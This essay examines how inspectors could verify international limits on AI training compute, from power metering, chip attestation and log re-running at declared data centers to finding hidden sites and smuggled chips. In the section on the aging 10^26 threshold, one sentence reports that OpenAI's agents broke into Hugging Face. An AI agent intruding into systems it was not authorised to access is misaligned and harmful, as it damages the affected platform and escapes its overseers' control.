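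Some of Baker's comparisons are persuasive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so disclosing the location of data centers doesn't seem an impossible demand. The good record of the strongest systems is less reassuring, since it can be partly due to the most determined cheats staying out. For nonproliferation, the strongest system includes the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access and that North Korea never accepted.

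Wasil and colleagues looked at what happened when states broke the rules in five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. An AI agreement might likewise depend on people inside laboratories and data centers to reveal violations. But all five cases involve members of an agreement, so they offer little guidance on states that never join.

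New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, may be more relevant to Washington and Beijing than North Korea is. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in response. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could inspect the other to check. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The two countries were peers with long experience of inspecting each other, yet their inspections ended over a war that the treaty did not cover.

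Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Governments also disagree about the danger, and no event has shocked them as Hiroshima did. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, while researchers have no equally accepted way to examine an AI system's internals and show that it will not cause harm.

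Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows which approaches have failed. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. That seems right for concepts and proposals, but a past failure is a useful warning only if its cause could recur. The laboratory work that exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992 depended on radioactive decay, and old computing jobs leave no similar evidence. The 2008 dispute over sampling began with an unwritten promise, and negotiators could make that mistake just as easily in an agreement about chips.

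## What could inspectors check in a declared data center?

Suppose a government declares a data center with 50,000 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, and states that no training run there in the past year exceeded 10^26 operations. According to Nvidia, each chip can do up to 312 trillion operations a second in the number format developers usually use for training, so the whole site could do at most 4.9 × 10^26 in a year. Large training runs commonly reach about half of the chips' peak speed, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take the entire site about five months.

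The government would find it hard to prove that no forbidden run took place. An operator can use records to show that a run happened, but not that there were no others. Inspectors would instead have to account for the chips' time, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. If inspectors confirmed that permitted work had filled 70 per cent of the year, the remaining time would be too short for a forbidden run, unless the operator got unusually high speeds out of its chips or combined them with chips elsewhere.

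As with a nuclear declaration, inspectors would need to check that the declaration is correct, meaning the declared jobs ran as described, and complete, meaning the chips did nothing else. Few of the tools for this are ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states cannot verify rules about data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that most methods need years of research, though they think physical access could often make up for missing technology.

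| Check | What it can show | What it depends on | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The most computing the site could do | Access to every room, and serial numbers that are hard to fake | Possible now |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has moved chips or opened equipment | Regular visits | Possible now |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the site cannot train large models efficiently | Access to the cabling | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
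| Power measurements | Departures from declared work, and a rough total | A meter the operator cannot alter | Tests on single chips and simulated sites |
| Network taps | What data entered and left | A tap on every outside connection | Early designs |
| Signed logs | That nobody has changed a record since signing it | A key that stays secret | Routine technology |
| Attestation by chips | What code and data a chip used | Secure chips from a maker both sides trust | On sale, but probably too weak to stop a state |
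| Re-running samples | That the logged work gives the logged results | Good records and a computer both sides trust | Promising tests, mostly on small models |

### Counting chips and slowing their links

Inspectors could begin with the IAEA's methods. They would count the chips, record the serial numbers and compare them with the declaration and with manufacturers' sales records. They would also look for hidden rooms, spare power cables and generators without meters. The IAEA visits nuclear plants during construction to look for concealed rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers. Between visits, seals and cameras would show whether anyone had swapped or removed equipment.

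At a smaller site, the chip count alone might be enough to verify the claim. 10,000 A100s running at full speed for a year would perform just under 10^26 operations. With 50,000, the count gives only an upper limit on the number of operations, so inspectors also need to find out what the chips were doing.

Inspectors could avoid much of that work if the operator agreed to slow down the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out mainly text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Such a site could serve users but could not train a large model efficiently, and inspectors could check the arrangement without reading any code. But the operator would have to give up any permitted training that needed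 fast links between groups.

### What electricity can reveal

Training makes a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether a simple meter on the incoming supply could detect this pattern. With five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of eight disguises worked against it, hiding training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. A full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, and in small experiments the disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent.

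These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data center. The method detects a regular rhythm, which other kinds of work can also produce. It would be most useful at a site where a government had promised not to train models at all, but the government in the example is allowed to train models below the threshold, so inspectors need to know how much computing took place as well as what kind.

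Electricity is a poor guide to the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how many hidden operations a meter reading could leave room for. An inspector who knows that the operator declared *D* operations has only a range for the energy each one used, from *l* to *u*. The inspector has to accept any total that honest work at the top of the range could explain. An operator whose declared work ran at the bottom of the range could spend the difference on something else. The number of hidden operations, *H*, is then limited by:

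*H* ≤ [(*u* − *l*) × *D* + *B*] ÷ *m*

*B* is the uncertainty about background energy use, such as cooling and idling, and *m* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

On an A100, the number format changed the energy per operation about 13-fold, and the data values changed it almost twofold. Even if inspectors knew the declared format, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. Kimpson and colleagues also built a schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy limit.

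If inspectors could re-run the declared work and knew the chips' clock speed, the worst case fell to 0.34. It fell to 0.059 if, in addition, the hidden work was similar to real AI computing and the chips had not been idle and cold. At the 50,000-chip site, 0.41 would mean about 2 × 10^26 hidden operations, twice the threshold, while 0.059 would mean about 3 × 10^25, which is below it. But these totals extend measurements of a single chip to a whole site, which the researchers did not attempt. They also say that nobody yet has a deployable way to check the clock speed, and without that check, re-running the work barely improves on the meter.

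Inspectors could instead measure the current supplied to each chip to test whether it is doing what the operator says. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current during declared work. Software then flagged any later current pattern that differed from the recording. It caught all 188 bursts of hidden training in a day of testing, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

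The weak point is the original recordings, which set the monitor's alarm level. If somebody accidentally leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, and inspectors will notice. If the operator mixes in some training, the monitor may fail to detect hidden training later. In one test, recordings with about 5 per cent training were enough to cause this. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the operator made the recordings, and would later need to test the monitor with known training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which is a reason to investigate and may have an innocent explanation. The experiment used a single chip and a model far smaller than any at the frontier, so it is weak evidence of how often inspectors would face alarms at a busy site.

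### What chips and networks can record

Network taps would record the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every connection between a data center and the outside world. It would store a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later ask the operator for the original data and have a secure computer check it against the hash, without reading the data themselves. The taps would make it harder to remove a secretly trained model from the site but would not directly stop the training. For that, inspectors would want taps on the links between chips. Baker and colleagues expect the most thorough version to require redesigned hardware, and encrypted traffic would be useless to inspectors without the key.

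Attestation could give more detail than any outside sensor. A chip would start only with approved software, log the code and data it used, and sign the log with a secret key. But the chip is hard to trust, because somebody might extract the key or build in a back door, and one government may have influence over the manufacturer. Such security features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

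A cheaper option is to add a separate processor next to each AI chip. In the design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, the processor sits in a sealed case and destroys its secrets if anyone breaks in. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably develop and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But in November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the attested monitoring software this kind of check needs does "not yet exist".

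### Re-running parts of the record

A signed log may be false from the start, so inspectors need a way to test its contents. During training, the operator could save the code, the order of the data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors would choose random intervals between checkpoints, repeat those training steps on a computer both sides trusted, and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

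They would not have to repeat much. If the operator has falsified a share *p* of the entries, the chance that a random sample of *k* entries includes at least one false one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1 per cent of the entries in a log are false, inspectors who check 300 entries at random have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. The size of the log hardly matters, so sampling could work even at a very large site.

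An operator might still invent a training run convincingly enough that the steps between checkpoints look right. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data, both of which inspectors could verify. Requiring a random starting point would also help inspectors catch an operator who reports one large run as three smaller ones to stay under the threshold, because the second and third would start with a model that was already partly trained. These defences have had only limited testing. Cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees, but *OVIG* (2026) finds that they require too much computation for routine training of large models.

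Inspectors can re-run only the jobs in the log, however good the method becomes. A hidden run would not stop the declared jobs from passing. Re-running therefore tests whether the log is accurate, but inspectors have to combine it with chip counts, power measurements or attestation to test whether the log is complete.

### Evidence the operator did not write

The IAEA could contradict North Korea's records in 1992 because the plutonium and the waste contained evidence of how the plant had made them. A chip contains no comparable evidence of what it calculated last year, but the output of those calculations might.

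Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) showed that the resulting differences are usually repeatable, although engineers often treat them as noise. Different cards of the same chip model gave identical results under the same conditions. Cankaya also wrote software that predicted every bit of the intermediate results in one part of a small language model on four types of Nvidia chip.

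If a job is logged as running on one type of chip but the saved output has the rounding errors of another, the log is wrong. A mismatch is better evidence than a match, as with isotopes, because some changes in batch size did not change the results. The tests covered only inference (running a finished model). Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but developers can choose repeatable versions, and according to Cankaya, frontier developers already prefer them.

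Like the isotopes at Yongbyon, a mismatch in rounding errors exposes a false entry without revealing how much the operator left out. The IAEA hoped to learn the missing amount from the volume of waste. The nearest equivalent for a data center is electricity use, which gives a rough total of the computing done, and the power company may have its own figures. Inspectors would need both rounding errors and electricity records.

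Inspectors could also examine the finished model. Memorization tends to be strongest for the data a checkpoint was trained on most recently, so they can test whether the declared order of the training data is plausible. They might also check whether the model is too capable for the amount of training the operator reported, though this evidence is weaker now that some frontier models have needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

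Employees may also know things that contradict the log. The published lists of contributors to three well-known models each contain between 287 and 1,254 names. Baker and colleagues suggest sending relevant staff on regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors control, so that an employee who reports something does not stand out. The method would probably work better in an open society than in North Korea, where officials accompanied the inspectors. It may become less useful as AI takes over more of the engineering.

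### Records to keep from the first day

Even if North Korea delayed access to its used fuel for years, the fuel could still hold some evidence. A chip's current, however, can only be measured while the chip is running. Camera footage and network traffic also have to be captured as they happen, so these recordings must start when the limits take effect.

Monitors compare later activity against recordings of normal work, and these recordings need to come from more than one session. When Kimpson used a few minutes from a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

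For training, the operator would need to keep the checkpoints, the code, the order of the data and the random starting values. Someone with everything else could recreate the checkpoints by repeating the run, but that might occupy an entire site for months, and the operator may have deleted the parts in dispute. For inference, Cankaya lists five things to record: the type of chip, the exact model, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size. The first four rarely change and may appear in other documents. Batch size can change at every step, so nobody could reliably reconstruct it later, but recording it adds only one number per step.

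The operator would not have to hand any of this over immediately. It could give inspectors a hash of each file and keep the file itself. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from the hash, but they could tell later whether the operator had changed the file.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' data would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a harder problem than cost, since some AI companies offer customers a guarantee that their data will not be kept. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping only a random sample, deleting data after a few days or letting customers store their own.

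Inspectors often get better at analysis, so deleting records early can destroy evidence they could have found later. Baker and colleagues make this point about stored code, which inspectors could re-examine as their methods improve. Knowing this might also deter operators from cheating. It would make sense to keep training records for years and customers' requests for only a short time. But an operator could describe hidden training as customer work, so inspectors would have to sample those requests before they were deleted.

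Unlike the Agreed Framework, an AI agreement could make preservation compulsory from the day of signature, even if governments postponed the inspections.

### If the state refuses

A government could object that the data center is military, as North Korea did about its suspected waste sites in 1993. For a data center, this may well be true. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a future treaty might have to cover that work. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

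Where full access is not possible, managed access could let inspectors follow a fixed route with escorts, counting chips and reading meters without seeing screens or documents. The government could also accept slow links between groups of chips instead of letting inspectors examine its work. An agreement might require a state that rejects one check to offer another that would establish the same fact. Inspectors would then learn more from a refusal to offer any alternative than from the original objection.

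Foreign devices are also likely to cause trouble, because a sensor or tap could contain equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose simple, published designs that both sides examine. The host would take apart a random selection of the devices, keep the rest off the internet and supervise inspectors as they collected the readings. A power clamp should be easier to accept than a network tap, since it is simpler and doesn't handle the data. Scale could still be an obstacle, since a sensor for every data center chip would mean millions of devices. One per rack would be enough if inspectors accepted less precision.

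A state may also object that a request relies on a rival's intelligence. In 1993 the IAEA could answer that its doubts had begun with its own samples. Agreed instruments would give AI inspectors the same defence. If an alarm at a declared site led automatically to a request for an explanation, then to a closer look at particular records, nobody would have to reveal a secret source. Inspectors could also choose some sites and records at random, so that a visit did not imply an accusation. Intelligence agencies might still influence where the inspectors looked, but the inspectors would have other grounds for their requests.

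If a state bars its data from leaving the country, as North Korea did with samples, inspectors could analyze the data there. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing cluster that both sides would guard, so that the host's models and training data could stay in the country. The inspecting side would supply the chips and control how they worked. The host would control the room, block radio signals, search people on their way out and allow only an agreed result to leave. Harack and colleagues describe a similar plan for a data center that both sides have checked, possibly in a neutral location. Scher and Thiergart call the computing infrastructure this requires "a tall order", but it is hard to see how re-running could work between rivals without it.

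### How much a check gives away

Daley argues that verification depends on separating data about compliance from a state's other secrets. Inspectors can do that for some checks but not for others.

A jointly guarded cluster comes closest. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit of information. Ten thousand such tests would reveal at most 10,000 bits, far too few to steal a model with 100 billion parameters, which contains 1.6 trillion bits when stored at 16 bits per parameter. But even a single answer can be sensitive, for example if it reveals whether a model trained on submarine recordings. The host would therefore want to restrict the tests, but if it knew all of them in advance, it could prepare for them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host approve a program that limits what the tests can do, while the tests themselves stay secret.

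Power measurements are harder to take without revealing secrets. In research that Kimpson and colleagues cite, a fast probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Such readings would also show an inspector which chips are training models and when. Other researchers have used the magnetic signals from a chip to work out the structure of the model it was running. A slow meter on the whole site reveals less, though the rhythm of training still depends partly on the size of the model and the layout of the hardware. One compromise is to analyse the readings inside a sealed device that reports only alarms. The host would then worry less about leaks, but both sides would have to trust a more complicated device.

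### Better inspectors, better spies

As Daley warns, AI can help analysts extract secrets from compliance data, so the methods that make inspections more effective could also make them more useful for espionage. Preserving records adds to the risk, because a file that seems harmless today may reveal much more to analysts in 2030.

The best reply is to limit what information leaves the building, however advanced the analysis inside becomes. If inspectors receive only a one-bit answer, even a better AI system cannot extract more than one bit from it. The host can keep old records while the inspectors hold only hashes of them. Scher and Thiergart also suggest an AI inspector, trusted by both sides, that could examine secret material and report only whether it complied with the agreement. They say this would require favourable developments in AI. Two rivals may also find it no easier to agree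 on an AI system than on a chip.

This reply is convincing for re-running samples if the cluster is secure. It is less convincing for inspectors who walk through a building, because they will remember its layout, cooling system and guards. A sealed device also cannot hide what a state must declare before any inspection begins, including the data center's location and number of chips.

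## Could a state hide enough computing power to matter?

Inspectors at a declared data center cannot detect chips in an undeclared one, just as no measurement at Yongbyon could have detected the enrichment plant at Kangson. Whether a state could hide a data center depends largely on how big it has to be, and that size is shrinking.

### Ten thousand chips

Suppose a state secretly assembles 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Training uses only part of a chip's peak speed, here 40 per cent, so the site performs:

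10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

A site with 10,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Using a less precise number format could roughly halve that time. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) estimates that an H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server, and adds 60 per cent for cooling. On those figures, the site would draw about 16 megawatts, as much as 13,000 American homes. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300 million.

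Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to the example.

| Start of the run | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
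| Now | 10^26 | 290 days | 10,000 | 16 MW |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 1,700 | 2.7 MW |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 280 | 0.4 MW |

The rate is uncertain. Parshall uses a threefold yearly gain for today's industry, but only 1.5-fold if an agreement also restricts AI research. At 1.5-fold, the first step in the table would take about four and a half years instead of one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, argues that the decline is far faster, about 60-fold a year, when developers are matching a capability that others have already reached. A critic replied that this result depended mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. But the critic agreed that later models match those models with much less computing. A hidden project would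 probably be catching up too, so its computing needs may fall faster than the frontier rate.

The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed far more slowly. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kilograms, and North Korea said it used 2 kilograms in its 2006 test. If so, the amount fell by two-thirds in six decades. A few kilograms missing from a 1992 declaration would be about as important today as it was then, while undeclared chips could become more important every year, at least until they broke down.

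### A threshold that ages

California set its threshold of 10^26 operations in 2025. By the end of 2026, Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models showed that some of the most capable ones were already below it.

Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

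If the computing needed falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. A technical body could propose changes to these limits, which an executive council including the United States and China could veto.

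Their ban would start below the amount of computing used to train some existing models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The 10,000-chip site could do 10^24 operations in three days. A limit that low leaves more room for future progress, but it also makes much smaller hidden sites worth finding.

### What satellites can find

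A large data center needs transmission lines, a substation and a lot of cooling equipment. Its builders pour foundations, take deliveries and hire hundreds of people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends infrared images as well as ordinary photographs, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

Outsiders can already measure known sites quite well. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database, estimates power and computing capacity from satellite images and permits. Its *Google Omaha* entry puts a Google site in Nebraska at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts. Epoch AI also uses land maps and permits for gas turbines, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. These methods work well in a country that publishes such records, but analysts studying a closed country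 would have to rely much more on images.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be before it is no longer recognisable in satellite images. It cites a test in which Joshua Clymer's software classified buildings from such images, identifying every data center above 10 megawatts and missing all four below that size. A 10-megawatt site, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate could power about 10,000 H100s, usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. At around 1 megawatt, a site's cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a smaller cluster of a hundred H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

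The 10,000-chip site is therefore just large enough for satellites to recognise. A year later, at Ho and colleagues' rate, a state could get the same result in the same time from a site that Clymer's software would probably miss. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one study that included few small sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the study mostly tested sites whose owners weren't hiding them. If a state builds underground or inside another heavy industrial plant, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

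Analysts also have to recognize what they see. A 10-megawatt building might be a permitted data center, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. China alone had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024, according to a report covered by George Washington University. An undeclared site among them might be visible and still lead to years of argument, as Kangson did.

### Following the electricity

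Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall considers groups of just 16 H100s, which with cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly 20 times as much as an American household. They would also draw it day and night, while most businesses use far less when they are closed. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six drew power as steadily as a group of AI chips would.

Utilities have found smaller loads than this. Sacramento's electricity company gave police looking for cannabis growers the names of customers whose use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. By the early 2010s, growers at roughly 4,000 sites in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility there compared the electricity entering each part of the network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

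This would not directly expose chips behind the meter of a much larger customer, so Parshall adds random inspections. If there are many hidden groups of chips, inspectors who visit a small share of the possible sites have a good chance of finding at least one, as with spot checks on a training log.

Parshall estimates that a run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 130 groups of 16 chips, and that about 235,000 American sites could each hide one of these groups. Visiting 2.3 per cent of the sites over the two years would reduce the chance of missing every group to 5 per cent. This would take about 2,650 inspections a year, while the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000. Under assumptions less favourable to the inspectors, they would need about 6,700 a year.

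For a run of 10^25 operations, the same two calculations give about 24,000 and 40,000 inspections a year, because inspectors would be looking for a tenth as many groups. Anthropic's proposed threshold would therefore require roughly six to nine times as many inspections as California's. All these figures assume that inspectors recognise the chips whenever they visit the right place.

Parshall allows two years for the search because a longer run would make little sense. As hardware, methods and budgets improve, a developer that waits can overtake one that started earlier. The longest run worth starting lasts:

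*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*H + *g*S + *g*I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, efficiency of methods, and spending. Parshall estimates that the longest run worth doing would last about two years under an agreement that slows all three, and about four and a half months at today's rates. At today's rates, inspectors would have much less time to find a run before it finished, and the developer in the 290-day example would do better to wait or buy more chips.

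The larger problem is that a state hiding a data center may also control the electricity data. Parshall's estimates are for the United States, where the authorities trust that data and want to find the chips. A government hiding its own data center could alter the records, generate the power itself or keep inspectors away from the right building. Electricity monitoring would still help an honest government find private clusters it didn't know about, but it gives a foreign rival much less assurance that nothing is hidden.

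### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than looking for secret data centers, because chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate and their supply chain is narrow. It depends on TSMC, three makers of fast memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement started.

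However, Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million AI chips already exist worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would still be enough for 100 sites like the one in the example.

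Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the facilities holding only about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to declare their chips, then checking the declarations against several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. They argue that even secret government projects probably bought chips through channels that investigators could trace at some point. But those records cover the original sale better than what happens afterwards, when owners resell chips, send them for repair, write them off as broken or lose them to smugglers.

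Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is too wide to be much use for a baseline count, and its upper end is close to Epoch's total for China. Known cases are much smaller. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, half the number in the example.

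Chinese manufacturing creates a different gap, because China would control the sales records. *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a report by the US congressional commission USCC, said China was working aggressively to overcome its deficit in advanced chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Diverting a twentieth of that maximum would have supplied 10,000 chips, though weaker ones than H100s, and output has presumably grown since. Inspectors in the factories could probably detect a diversion on that scale, but they would need China's permission to be there.

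Chips could also help prove where they are. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a chip messages and time its replies, which it signs with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The check reveals only a general location, which makes it easier for a suspicious government to accept. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

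Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing chips lacked firmware for such tracking. Owners would have to install an update and could refuse. The method also could not locate a chip that never replied. It would mainly help ensure that chips did not disappear after inspectors had counted them.

### Is a baseline count still possible?

A rough count of chips is probably still possible if the United States and China both cooperate. Most chips belong to large companies that keep good records and use their hardware openly. An exact count is already impossible, because nobody can reconstruct every resale and smuggling route. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start collecting intelligence on where chips are before any agreement takes effect. This seems sensible, since sales become harder to trace as time passes.

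Even a very good count would miss many chips. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for joint US-Chinese regulation of AI, aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). If the world's stock were still 20.2 million, the untracked 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. Together, at the speed in the example, they could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten days.

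How much hidden computing power matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If declared developers were allowed to keep training larger models, a hidden project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would probably stay well behind them. Under a halt, the declared developers would stop advancing and the hidden project could overtake them. A stricter agreement therefore needs a more complete count of chips, unless it also slows the research that makes hidden chips more useful.

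The United States could also hide the same shortfall more easily than China could. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. Hiding 300,000 chips would take more than a quarter of the number Epoch attributes to China, and China's declared companies would notice the shortage. The United States could hide the same number with much less effect on its industry. China might therefore want a more intrusive count than the United States does.

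Plan A assumes that the world has ten years before computing that nobody can track becomes a serious problem. backslashN questioned this assumption after Kaplan's disclosure, because the plan would publish advances in AI methods on the premise that every cluster able to exploit them was monitored. The disclosure makes a ten-year margin look optimistic, though it does not show that small unmonitored clusters are already dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* also says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and is still substantially uncertain.

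### Split training runs and stolen models

A state might not need to keep its chips in one large building. Newer training methods let separate groups of chips work for longer before they compare results, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody knows how well such methods would work at the frontier, but warns that they could make large training runs physically undetectable within a decade. It also compares spreading a run across several cloud companies to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports.

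*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the cost of breaking various limits with hardware too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule. The hardware would cost less than $2 million for the draft treaty's limit, $31 million for the European Union's threshold and $3.8 billion for California's. Parshall adapted the same simulator but found that about 2,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in two years, which would cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. The two studies make different assumptions about the hardware and the run, so neither figure is a reliable price for cheating, but both find that lower thresholds are much cheaper to break.

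Rahman thinks a combination of chip registries, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work could close the gap. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, where Scher works, puts particular weight on whistleblowers. It argues that a very large distributed training run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that nobody could guarantee the technicians' silence.

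That argument is much weaker for a smaller run. Parshall estimates that a group of 16 chips needs a technician's visit about once a year, so one or two people could maintain the 130 groups in the American example. Electricians and building staff might also notice, but the conspiracy would still be small. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

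Rewards for informants can help where people can safely claim them. Wasil and colleagues cite three informants who shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, an American bank. But an engineer in a closed state would have to trust a foreign government to get their family out. North Korea operated Kangson for years without the public learning of it, although the plant must have had many workers.

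A state could also steal a finished model instead of training one. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the security needed to stop the most capable governments, whose cyber-espionage agencies can have more than 1,000 people and run operations lasting years. Counting chips or surveying buildings would not detect the theft, although the thief would still need chips to run the model widely. If an agreement is meant to keep a dangerous model out of a rival's hands, protecting the model may matter as much as finding the rival's data centers.

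### North Korea's own computing

No reliable public figure exists for how many advanced chips North Korea has. Since December 2017, the UN Security Council has banned other countries from sending it machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips. The North Korean government is still interested in AI. A January 2024 study published by 38 North found that North Korean scientists had used machine learning for work on reactor safety and war games, and that some had collaborated with researchers abroad, including in China. In March 2025, state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI. All of this work requires far fewer than 10,000 H100s.

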